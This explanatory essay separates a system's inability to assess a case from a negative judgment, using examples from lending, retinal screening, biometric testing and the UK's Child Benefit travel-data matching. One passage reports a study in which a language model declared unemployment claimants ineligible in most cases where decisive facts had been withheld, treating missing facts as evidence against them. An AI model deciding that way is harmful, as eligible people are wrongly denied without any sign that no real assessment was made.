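# Separating inability to assess from negative judgment in automated decisions

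## What separates a negative judgment from no judgment

Automated decision systems sort cases into those that meet a standard and those that do not. Banks use them for loan applications, benefit agencies for claims, clinics for medical images and schools for essays. Sometimes the system cannot evaluate a case, for example because a scan is too blurred or a record never arrives. Many systems have no way to report this, so they return a low score or a denial, which looks the same as a negative judgment.

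Suppose a system receives 1,000 loan applications. It assesses 900, of which 700 pass and 200 fail, and cannot assess the other 100. If the system records only a score and gives unassessed applications a zero, its report shows 300 low scores. A manager would put the failure rate at 30%, but the rate was about 22% among the assessed applications and could be anywhere from 20% to 30% for the whole batch. A third of the applicants with low scores were never assessed, and they cannot learn this from the score.

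The 200 applicants received a negative judgment, which is a finding, based on an evaluation of adequate evidence, that the input does not meet the standard. The other 100 are cases of inability to assess, in which the system lacks the evidence, competence or working components to reach any finding. A system abstains when it explicitly reports that it is giving no judgment on an input. Because abstention is an output and inability is a condition, either can occur without the other. The system in the example did not abstain on any of the 100 applications it was unable to assess, and another system might abstain on cases it could have decided.

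Evidence can be adequate without being complete. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who is currently bankrupt, and an application shows a bankruptcy but lacks its income page. The missing page cannot change the outcome, so a refusal is a proper negative judgment. A rule that abstains whenever a field is blank would wrongly abstain here. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests language models on clinical scoring systems, using incomplete cases that can be decided and others that can't. The models' most common error was judging too early, but they also answered "unable to determine" when the information was sufficient. Success on one kind of case tended to accompany failure on the other.

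The distinction matters because a negative judgment and no judgment should lead to different next steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested language models on Polish public procurement appeals, labeled allegations "undecidable" when the case description lacked the necessary facts. A tribunal dismisses an unfounded allegation, but it would normally respond to an undecidable one by asking for more material or making a ruling on evidence.

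Inability to assess can also be mistaken for a favourable judgment. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a system that looks for faults in recorded Wi-Fi traffic, with separate verdicts for "insufficient evidence" and "no issue found". A recording that stops halfway through an exchange doesn't contain enough evidence to establish a fault or rule one out, but without the extra verdict the models had to pick one. *Operational Identity* (2026) makes the same distinction for software audits, giving a system with an "indeterminate" result the same status as one that nobody has examined. Counting that result as a pass would reward operators whose systems auditors cannot inspect.

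### Four causes of inability

The 100 unread applications need not share a cause, and the cause determines what the operator should do about them.

| Cause | An application among the 100 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate input | The income page is blurred or absent | Ask the applicant to resubmit |
| Evidence that fits both answers | Pay slips and tax return imply different incomes, one above the lender's minimum and one below | Send the case to a person for review |
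| Input outside the model's competence | The applicant lives on seasonal fishing income, and the model learned from salaried employees | Use another method of assessment |
| Technical fault | The income registry does not respond | Retry |

A better model does not fix inadequate input, because the problem is in the information. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating governance reviews, gives a short proof. Let I(x) be everything the system may observe about case x, and V(x) the set of correct outputs. Suppose I(x₁) = I(x₂), but V(x₁) and V(x₂) have no member in common. Any system that uses only I must produce the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, for both cases, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer on each. In the paper's example, two cases had identical text in all 26 Word documents, but a supplier's due-diligence status, stored in a separate data file, changed the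 correct decision from "go" to "rework". A human who read only the Word documents could not have told the cases apart either.

Systems often decide such cases anyway. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, wrote questions about unemployment insurance in Colorado and withheld decisive facts from 139 of them. With only a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139, though none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. The researchers constructed the gaps themselves, and real files are messier, but the model treated missing facts as evidence against the claimant. They also distinguish the problem from calibration, the property that cases given a probability of 80% turn out positive about 80% of the time. Calibration concerns how sure a model should be of its answer given the information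 it has, which leaves open the prior question of whether that information supports any answer.

Machine learning researchers have names for the two middle causes in the table. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call it ambiguity rejection when a model abstains because the evidence fits more than one answer, and novelty rejection when the input is unlike its training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same terms. More training data can reduce novelty rejections if it includes people like the fisherman, but it may not reduce ambiguity rejections, because some applicants with identical files will repay and others will default.

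*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) uses this difference to justify abstaining only for lack of knowledge. Its predictor abstains when its expected regret, the extra loss expected from uncertainty about the true odds, exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. If there is little doubt that a case is a toss-up, the expected regret is small and the predictor answers. This is sensible for a forecaster, but a lender that wants a person to review toss-ups would need a further rule.

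Ambiguity and novelty are also symptoms that the model registers, and each can have several causes. Hendrickx and colleagues trace some ambiguity to missing features and some novelty to broken sensors. A missing income page can therefore make a case look ambiguous, and a failed instrument can make an applicant look unusual. An operator who watched only the model's uncertainty would send reviewers cases that needed a retry. In *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*, Amornbunchornvej (2026) objects on similar grounds to any single confidence figure, because it shows that a system declined but not why. Heproposes a decision unit that, whenever it halts without acting, must return a record of the cause, such as a conflict between permitted actions or content it cannot represent. He proves that every run ends with exactly one such record. The paper includes no experiments, and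 the record can name only causes the designer built into the unit.

### Where the cause drops out

A decision pipeline typically has six stages. Intake collects the application and fetches outside records. The system checks whether the material is fit to assess, a model computes a score, and a threshold converts the score into pass or fail. The system then records the outcome, and a person or another program acts on it by paying, refusing or writing to the applicant.

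Records of technical faults tend to be lost at intake. If the income registry times out and the software stores an empty field, the applicant appears to have no income at every later stage. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a standards body's draft language for rules on who may use which computer resources, shows how easily this happens. When a value needed by a rule is missing, the result is "Indeterminate" if a setting named MustBePresent is true. The setting is false by default, in which case the rule receives an empty collection and evaluation continues.

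In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) measured how often a simulated credit pipeline decided cases it should have escalated. Of 23,000 synthetic cases, 3,582 lacked a response from some data source that the compliance decision required, so the correct outcome was escalation to a human who could decide them. A pipeline that ignored whether its sources had responded decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Adding a layer to catch and repair errors reduced the share to 6.5%, but Akhtyamov assumed that layer's success rates, 85% for detection and 92% for correction. The simulation is therefore better evidence of where a pipeline loses track of a missing response than of how well a real product would recover from one.

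Inadequate input gets past the input check, if the pipeline has one. A test that a file exists will accept a blurred page, and the software may then fill the unreadable field with a zero. An ordinary model returns a prediction for whatever it receives, including input outside its competence, so the score doesn't show that the model was unable to assess the case. Ambiguity can still be visible after scoring, as a value near the middle of the scale, but a single threshold hides it. With a cut-off of 0.5, an application at 0.49 and one at 0.02 both become "fail". Some systems keep the doubtful cases separate with a second threshold, on confidence.

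A record with only a score field loses all four causes. The OASIS draft of ACAL instead allows four decisions, Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable (when no policy applies to the request), and has separate status codes for a missing attribute, a syntax error and a processing error. The distinction can still be lost when the decision is enforced. The component that enforces decisions must allow access on Permit and refuse it on Deny, but the draft doesn't define what the basic version of that component does on Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Two installations could therefore both follow the standard while one allows an unassessed request and the other refuses it.

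### Failing closed and failing open

An operator has to do something with an unassessed case, even if only temporarily. Failing closed means denying or blocking by default when no judgment can be reached, as a shop's card terminal does if it declines every payment while its link to the bank is down. Failing open means approving or allowing by default instead, as a car-park barrier does if it lifts whenever its ticket reader breaks. The batch contains 200 negative judgments under either policy, but failing closed produces 700 approvals and 300 denials, while failing open produces 800 approvals and 200 denials.

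Security engineers have good reason to prefer the closed default, which denies access when an error occurs. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, describes products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary, such as the most permissive access settings. An intruder who can cause an error can then gain access. This argument is weaker for benefit claims, where the person refused may be someone the scheme is meant to pay.

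Neither default requires anyone to falsify the record. A lender can withhold money from all 100 applicants whose applications went unread and still write "not assessed" in their files, which allows a resubmission or a retry. The harm occurs when the file records the default action in place of the reason for it.

### Why a middling score will not do

Giving each of the 100 applications a score of 0.5 would not show that they could not be assessed, because 0.5 can also mean that an applicant is as likely to default as to repay. That is a finding, and it may rest on a great deal of evidence. A lender with a cut-off of 0.6 would also reject every 0.5 automatically. Hendrickx and colleagues write abstention as a separate symbol, ∅, added to the set of possible answers. Because ∅ is not a score, no cut-off applies to it.

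In *Abstaining machine learning*, Schuster (2025) compares abstention with what philosophers call suspended judgment, a neutral stance alongside belief and disbelief. A person may suspend judgment with almost no evidence either way, or with plenty of evidence that balances. A score of 0.5 alone does not distinguish these two situations.

According to Schuster, whether a machine's abstention resembles suspended judgment depends on how engineers build the machine. In an "attached" system, a separate component called the rejector works before or after the predictor. If it works after, the predictor computes an ordinary answer, such as "fail", and the rejector then tests whether that answer is certain enough to release. Schuster argues that this is not suspended judgment, because the system has already settled the original question and the abstention concerns a different one. In practice, the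 provisional "fail" still exists somewhere in the software, and a later stage that reads the wrong field will pick it up.

In a "merged" system, the model learns to abstain as one of its possible outputs. Engineers can label some training examples "abstain" by hand, or they can change the penalties used in training. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and perhaps 0.2 for abstaining, the model learns to abstain when a guess would have a higher average penalty. Schuster prefers merged systems, partly because they can give better explanations. In one experiment she reports, researchers put a smudge on a tenth of the training images and randomised the labels of those images. The model learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that the smudge was the decisive feature. An attached system that tests answers afterwards can show little more than that certainty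 fell below the threshold.

Schuster's case is strongest for ambiguous inputs. She accepts that an explanation is always available for an input unlike the training data, but finds it uninformative. Hendrickx and colleagues list transparency as one advantage of a separate rejector that runs before the predictor. Another is that engineers can add one to a system already in use. This simpler arrangement is probably better for the applicant with the blurred income page, because the rejector can identify the page and the system never produces a provisional "fail".

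## Checking whether an input can be judged at all

A lender can use an input check to catch a blurred income page before the model scores the application. The check decides only whether the model can assess the material, and the model decides whether the applicant qualifies.

For a loan application, the check would start by confirming that the required fields have entries, each file opens, and the upload contains every page. It would then identify the language, because a model trained on English documents can return a meaningless score for a Polish one. Texas attaches codes to school essays with problems of this kind. Next, it would check legibility, and then scope, which is whether the developers built the model for this type of case. An image quality test would not detect that a sharp photograph of a child's eye is out of scope for a model validated only on adults. Google Research's *Improving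 breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a deployment at 12 London screening sites in which researchers assessed automated eligibility checks as a separate task.

The check needs its own output, because a clerk who sees "page 3 unreadable" can ask for a new copy, while a score of 0.1 gives the clerk no reason to. A separate output also lets engineers measure the check's errors and adjust its strictness without moving the pass mark. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate rejector that runs before the predictor cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. It may reject a blurred page on which the income figure is still legible, or accept a sharp one that the model regularly misreads.

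### Bad input without an effective check

A scoring model that receives bad input usually returns an ordinary-looking answer. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports a test of a model that estimates bone age from X-rays. When researchers turned the images upside down, the predicted bone age fell from 135.2 months to 97.8, and the average error rose from 6.9 months to 45.2. A doctor who saw only the estimate of 97.8 months would have no reason to suspect that the image was upside down.

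A check that accepts nearly everything still lets a system judge inputs that are too poor to assess. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, at a community health centre in India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable because the photographs were too poor to support a diagnosis. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens. The software rejected only four eyes in total and graded 46 of the 50. Some of those grades may have been right, but the clinic had no warning that they were based on images human graders would have rejected.

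### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's retinal screening system had a much stricter check, and its use in Thailand shows that an explicit abstention can still burden patients. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to answer. Google's system had identified retinal disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could, in principle, return a result in less than 10 minutes.

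Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months they regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, watching nurses screen patients and interviewing the nurses about the work. A study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time. Observation and interviews are good evidence of why photographs failed and what happened next, but weaker evidence of how often photographs would fail in another country.

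The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It had learned from high-quality scans, and its developers had set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, since a blur or dark area might hide signs of disease. The nurses often photographed dozens of patients an hour in poor light. Ng's *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a commentary on the study, mentions clinics that took pictures with the ceiling lights on. It also describes a nurse who couldn't get one clean image of a retina, took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair. The software couldn't accept them as a single input.

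Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, particularly when they believed the rejected scan showed a healthy eye, and some retook or edited images to get them accepted. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they were concerned about the time, cost and travel of referrals.

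The clinics also had slow uploads, a separate problem from dark photographs that needed a different fix. The system processed images on remote servers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day.

The system reported "ungradable" separately from a finding of disease, but the study's protocol required the same action for both, an automatic referral to an ophthalmologist. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, the lead researcher, explains that the team changed this by having eye specialists review the ungradable images together with the patients' medical records and refer only the patients who needed it. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety,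 but gives no figures.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred in a trial at nine Thai primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. That total combines patients with retinal disease, ungradable images or low visual acuity. It is the right number for planning hospital appointments, but readers cannot tell from it how many patients were found to have retinal disease.

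### How often current systems give no result

Recent studies report very different rates of ungradable photographs. In a Spanish screening programme, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) found that the EyeArt system could grade 1,992 of 1,996 photographs. In Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) found that 159 of 1,357 participants (11.7%) had no gradable eye. Google's system has now screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 images, one per patient. The system had called 20.9% of them ungradable, close to the share in Thailand years earlier.

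These programmes differ in their cameras, lighting, patients' ages, how strict the software is, and the unit they count. One bad photograph out of four is a 25% failure rate for images, but the patient may still get a result. Eye drops that widen the pupil also affect failure rates. The Indian clinics took up to three photographs of each eye without drops, and used drops only if every photograph failed. This gives the patient another chance during the same visit, but the check has to run while the patient is still there.

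The effect on accuracy is clearest in Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, which tested two systems on retinal photographs of 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. An ophthalmologist also examined every patient with dilated pupils, so the researchers knew the condition of people whose photographs could not be graded. In 2018, one of the systems, IDx-DR, became the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy to be cleared by US regulators. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) lists it as LumineticsCore. It either grades retinopathy as none, mild, moderate or severe, or returns "not analysable".

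IDx-DR returned "not analysable" for 438 patients (25.5%). Another 98 had no photographs, and 35 had an incomplete set. Here, "disease" means more than mild retinopathy, the usual threshold for referral. The study's percentages correspond to the following numbers of patients.

| IDx-DR result | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 165 | 164 | 329 |
| Negative | 18 | 798 | 816 |
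| No result | 130 | 441 | 571 |
| Total | 313 | 1,403 | 1,716 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test detects, was 90.2% (165 of 183) among patients who received a result and 52.7% (165 of 313) among all patients. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, was 83.0% and 56.9% for the same two groups. The software's performance on readable photographs is identical in both calculations, but the lower figures count everyone without a result as an error.

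Whether that is fair depends on what the clinic does next. If it sends all 571 patients to an ophthalmologist, 295 of the 313 people with disease (94%) get an examination, but the clinic makes 900 referrals in total, including 605 for people who did not need one. If it sends the 571 home, it misses 148 people with disease instead of 18. A buyer who saw only the 90.2% could not tell which outcome to expect. They would also need to know the share of patients without a result and the follow-up policy.

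About 23% of the patients without a result had disease, compared with 16% of those whom IDx-DR assessed. The patients without a result also included 56 of the 134 with severe retinopathy. Leaving them out of an accuracy figure therefore removes a group in which disease is unusually common. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) says that such patients are usually referred for a similar reason, since about half of them have a significant eye problem of some kind.

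The German failure rate is probably high for IDx-DR, because nobody in the study received eye drops before the photographs. In the trial that preceded US clearance, about 8% of patients (73 of 892) could not get a full analysis. Studies often leave out ungradable images when reporting results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review of screening in poorer countries in which nearly 31 studies had done so.

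### Failure to acquire and failure to match

Biometric testing has a standard way of distinguishing these two kinds of failure. When someone uses a fingerprint to open a door, the system must first obtain a usable print and then compare it with the one on file. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines a failure to acquire as a failure to produce features suitable for comparison. This can happen because the person has an injured finger, the sensor captures nothing, the software extracts no features, or the sample falls below the quality threshold. In a false non-match, the system completes the comparison but wrongly concludes that the prints come from different people.

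The person remains outside the door in either case, so the standard combines the two in a false reject rate. For a system that allows one attempt,

FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

where FRR is the false reject rate, FTA the failure-to-acquire rate and FNMR the false non-match rate. The factor (1 − FTA) is there because only people with a usable sample reach the comparison.

Suppose 1,000 employees each try the door once. The sensor fails to get a usable print from 50 of them, so the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is 5%. The system compares the other 950 prints and wrongly rejects 19, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 2%. The false reject rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or 69 of the 1,000 employees. A better matching algorithm would not have helped 50 of those 69, because the system never compared their prints.

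Now suppose the operator demands clearer prints. FTA rises to 10%, and because the remaining prints are easier to compare, FNMR falls to 1%. The matcher appears to make half as many errors, yet the false reject rate has risen to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, or 109 people in 1,000. To prevent this confusion, ISO/IEC requires testers to calculate the rates at the same quality setting and report that setting. Testers must also record every attempt, including failures to acquire. ISO/IEC also warns that some vendors' software saves an attempt only when it matches, which would make the error rate look too low.

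Some people fail even earlier because the system can't create a reference print for them. If that happened to 3% of employees, and the original rates applied to the rest, the standard's generalized false reject rate would be 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.069, or about 9.7%.

The same formula reproduces the German retinal result. Among the 313 patients with disease, 41.5% had no result, and IDx-DR missed 9.8% of those it assessed. The formula gives 0.415 + 0.585 × 0.098, or about 0.47, which agrees with the 47.3% of diseased patients whom the system did not detect. This assumes that patients without a result are not referred. A clinic that refers all of them would not count the 41.5% as missed disease, though it would still have to pay for the appointments.

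### Checks that reject usable inputs

An input check is itself a classifier, and it makes mistakes in both directions. In *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), a retinal quality check had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.91, so it rejected about 7% of usable images and accepted about 9% of unusable ones.

Google's system in India rejected more images than specialists did. It called 947 of the 4,537 images ungradable, while a panel of ophthalmologists called 596 ungradable, so at least 351 of the rejected images were good enough for the specialists. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the threshold to protect the accuracy of the disease model that runs afterwards, and that an institution could in principle choose another setting. On the images it did grade, the system detected 97.0% of cases of severe or worse retinopathy. The strict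 check probably contributed to that figure, but it also meant that patients were referred if the image of even one eye was rejected.

The gap is sometimes wider. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) describes a study in which the software found 36% of images ungradable and the ophthalmologist 16%. The software would have referred 41% of cases, compared with 24% under manual diagnosis. Human readers also differ from one another. In the 2019 comparison of eye care providers, individual readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable, so a developer can make a check look too strict or too lax by choosing which reader to compare it with.

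Rules about required fields can also exclude people whom the model could assess. IDx-DR needs four photographs, two of each eye, which a patient with only one eye cannot provide. The other system in the German study, RetCAD, accepts one to eight photographs per eye and will assess a single eye. It also grades every image, adding a warning and a suggested referral when its quality score for the image is below 25 out of 100. With this approach, RetCAD produced a result for 94.3% of patients, compared with 66.7% for IDx-DR.

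RetCAD's wider coverage at first came with more missed disease. If the clinic had referred every patient with a positive result or no result, RetCAD at its standard setting would have missed 13 severe cases, and IDx-DR would have missed two. Poschkamp and colleagues then lowered RetCAD's referral threshold, which cut its missed severe cases to two, with 766 referrals compared with 900 for IDx-DR. They chose and tested that threshold on the same patients, so it may perform less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that missed severe cases can be kept this low without refusing to grade a quarter of patients. However, RetCAD produces a grade even when it also issues a warning not to rely on it. The researchers used the grades and ignored the warnings when they calculated accuracy, and a clinic's software could do the same by accident.

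### Rejection rates in different groups

A uniform quality threshold can exclude some groups more often than others. In the Indian sample, Google's system classified 32.5% of images from patients over 60 as ungradable, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. The gap between men (22.2%) and women (19.5%) was much smaller. The ophthalmologists also found more ungradable images among older patients and men, so the software was not the only cause of these differences. Brant and colleagues suggest that the age gap arises because older people more often have clouded eyes and pupils that do not open fully. They could not measure how much each contributed because the clinics took no photographs of the front of the eye.

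An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected inputs will not show whether some groups are rejected more often than others. Suppose a fingerprint system has a false non-match rate of 2% for both office workers and bricklayers, but fails to acquire a print from 2% of the office workers and 12% of the bricklayers, whose fingertips are more worn. The false reject rates, which include failures to acquire, are then about 4% and 14%. ISO/IEC notes that separate error rates for demographic groups can be useful, but does not require them. Some comparisons are also hard to make. Poschkamp and colleagues could not compare ethnic groups because German law restricts the routine collection of that information.

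Lowering the threshold for older patients would give more of them a result, but some of those results would come from images that hide disease. The better response depends on why the photograph failed. Eye drops can help a patient with small pupils, who may then get a result at the same visit. A patient with a cataract may need an ophthalmologist whatever the retina looks like, so the referral is useful. If the system outputs only "ungradable", the nurse can't tell which of these problems the patient has.

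## When missing records are treated as evidence against a person

An input check can examine a blurred photograph, but not a record that never arrived. Software can easily turn that absence into a fact about the person. A program may fill a blank field with zero or the worst value allowed. It may search another organisation's database, find no matching record and treat this as contradicting the person's claim. An agency may also write to someone, get no reply and conclude that the person does not qualify.

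### Blanks and default values

Suppose the lender requires an average income of at least £1,500 a month over three months. An applicant's payslips show £2,000 for January and £2,000 for February, but the March payslip failed to upload. If the software enters zero for March, the average is £1,333 and the applicant fails. If it enters the average of the other two months, the applicant passes. Replacing a missing value with an estimate is called imputation. The estimate is reasonable for someone on a steady wage but wrong for someone who lost their job in February. In either case, nobody reading the file later can tell that the March figure is a guess unless the software also records that the original was missing.

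The lender can check whether the blank matters by trying extreme values. If March income is x, the average is (4,000 + x)/3, which reaches £1,500 only when x is at least £500. The applicant might have earned more or less than that, so the lender cannot assess the application without the payslip. If the minimum were £1,300, the applicant would pass even with no income in March, and the lender could approve the loan straight away. A worst-case value is useful for this test, but it is not evidence of what the applicant earned.

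A default can also be a category, such as "not disabled". KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (2026) describes how Michigan refused Marie Noon coverage under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Noon has a rare inflammatory arthritis and qualified through a scheme for disabled adults who work. For some people with disabilities, Medicaid is supposed to count only half their earnings. The state told Noon in a notice that she was not disabled, and found that she earned too much. Her attorney believes that the computer system failed to identify her as disabled, although the state already had the information, and therefore applied the wrong income formula. Noon applied in August 2025 and got coverage the following January, after paying hundreds of dollars for medicines.

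Michigan and Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, declined to answer detailed questions about Noon's case, so the technical cause remains the attorney's inference. Deloitte said it had found no anomalies "causing routine denials" to people with disabilities, and the state said it knew of no systemic problem. In 2024, advocates complained that Michigan was automatically moving disabled people into a limited plan for family planning and sexual health. Since January 2025, the system has blocked approval of that plan until it has evaluated the person for every other kind of coverage. The state says it did not make the change to correct errors, but the change prevents the system from putting people in the limited plan by default before assessing their other claims.

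### Missing at random and not at random

Whether a blank can count as evidence depends on why it is blank. Let Y be the applicant's March income, X everything else the lender knows about the applicant, and M = 1 if the March payslip is missing. Statisticians call the income missing at random if

P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1 | X)

Payslips are "missing at random" if, among applicants with the same known characteristics X, the chance of a missing payslip does not depend on income. The name is slightly misleading because that chance can still depend on X. For example, older applicants might lose more pages because they send paper forms. As long as income makes no difference among applicants of the same age, the lender learns nothing more about income from a missing payslip than it already knows from age.

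The income is missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on Y even after the lender has accounted for X. This would happen if people who earned nothing in March tended to leave the payslip out. The blank would then be evidence, though perhaps weak, of low income. The lender cannot tell from its own files whether this is happening, because it would need the missing incomes to check. It has to obtain some of them another way.

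### Child Benefit and the missing return journeys

A recent British case shows what happens when an agency acts on a gap in records that is informative but unreliable. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. Most claimants do not have to reconfirm that they qualify until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of HMRC's attempt to find such families.

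HMRC arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants' names, birth dates and other details against airline data. The Home Office returned the details of anyone who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The matching used a fixed rule, with no learned model, and HMRC says its staff made every decision to suspend or end a payment.

The airline data mainly came from details that passengers give before travelling, so they showed an intention to fly. They could show an outward journey and no return for a parent who cancelled a trip, came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, or flew out of Belfast and back to Dublin, then crossed the open land border. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived. *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, from The Detail, a news outlet that helped expose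 the problem, describes a woman whose benefit stopped over a trip to Norway that she never made because the wedding she planned to attend was cancelled. Another woman had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and received 4,262 matches. It dropped 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced compliance staff then searched payroll records for signs of a continuing job in the UK, which removed another 527. A payroll record was good evidence that someone still lived in the country, but a missing record was much weaker evidence that they had left, because the payroll system does not cover self-employed people. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants. It suspended their payments immediately, asked for evidence afterwards, and ended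 payments to anyone who did not reply.

The National Audit Office identified three main changes before the first full rollout in August 2025. First, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. It had intended to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. HMRC decided that these workers could not make the judgments needed to read payroll records, where a pension or a job with an international employer can look like work in the UK. Second, the Home Office accidentally searched the previous five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. This made HMRC more likely to question a claim over an absence that had ended before the child was born. Third, for travel to most European countries, HMRC sent people an untested form with 73 questions.

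By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. Many eligible parents began calling, and at the end of the month HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It let claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, and trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check. That check led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. The table gives the outcomes in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
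|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC attributes the fall from 54% to 38% to the telephone option, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. Moving the payroll check does not explain the fall, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared, whenever it took place. The effect of moving the check is clearer among families whose payments were suspended. In the pilot, 61% of them turned out to be ineligible, against 38% in the rollout. If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 families before suspending anyone, the rollout figure would have been 9,010 out of 18,467, or about 49%.

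### Why a small error rate produces many wrong matches

An invented example shows why a missing return record can be informative and still be wrong about most people. Suppose that 1% of the travellers an agency checks have emigrated. Of the emigrants, 95% have no return record, and neither do 3% of the people who still live in the country. Among 10,000 travellers, 100 have emigrated and 95 of those lack a return record. Of the 9,900 residents, 297 lack one too. The agency therefore flags 392 people, of whom 95 have emigrated. Bayes' rule, which turns these rates into the probability that a flagged person has emigrated, gives the same answer:

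P(emigrated | no return record) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99) ≈ 0.24

The missing record raises the probability of emigration from 1% to about 24%. This large increase may well justify a letter, but about three-quarters of the people flagged still live in the country. Residents outnumber emigrants by 99 to 1, so even the small share of residents with missing records is a larger group than the emigrants who are flagged.

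A second source of evidence can change the result considerably. Suppose payroll records show a current job for 60% of the flagged residents and 5% of the flagged emigrants, and the agency stops flagging anyone with a current job. About 119 residents and 90 emigrants remain flagged, so the share of emigrants rises to 43%. The agency no longer flags five of the emigrants, but it spares 178 residents an enquiry.

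HMRC's matches were more accurate than this. In the pilot's sample of 200,000, it eventually judged 2,245 flagged claimants ineligible and 1,938 eligible. Those 1,938 were about 1% of all eligible claimants in the sample but 46% of the matches HMRC investigated.

Data matching works much better when it relies on an existing record than on a missing one. The UK's benefits department tells HMRC when a young person starts to receive benefits in their own right, which ends a parent's entitlement to Child Benefit for them. In *Social Security Benefits*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Tomlinson (2026) describes this method as close to 100% effective, because the department is reporting an actual award. HMRC's travel match relied on finding no record of a return, which could be due to emigration or any of the gaps in the airline data.

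### How many eligible families lost payments

Public figures for the number of families HMRC wrongly suspended range from about 3,700 to 17,000. They vary partly because HMRC was still closing cases. HMRC had also made recording errors, and in 2026 it published corrected figures for the same months.

| End of month | Eligible families, as first reported | Eligible families, as later corrected |
|---|---|---|
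| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |

The November count comes from Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, and the other two first reports are in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a parliamentary hearing transcript. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter from HMRC, explains that HMRC had counted some cases it had assessed for risk but never opened as enquiries. Correcting this lowered the total from about 17,000 to 13,700 in March, although HMRC was still finding more eligible families.

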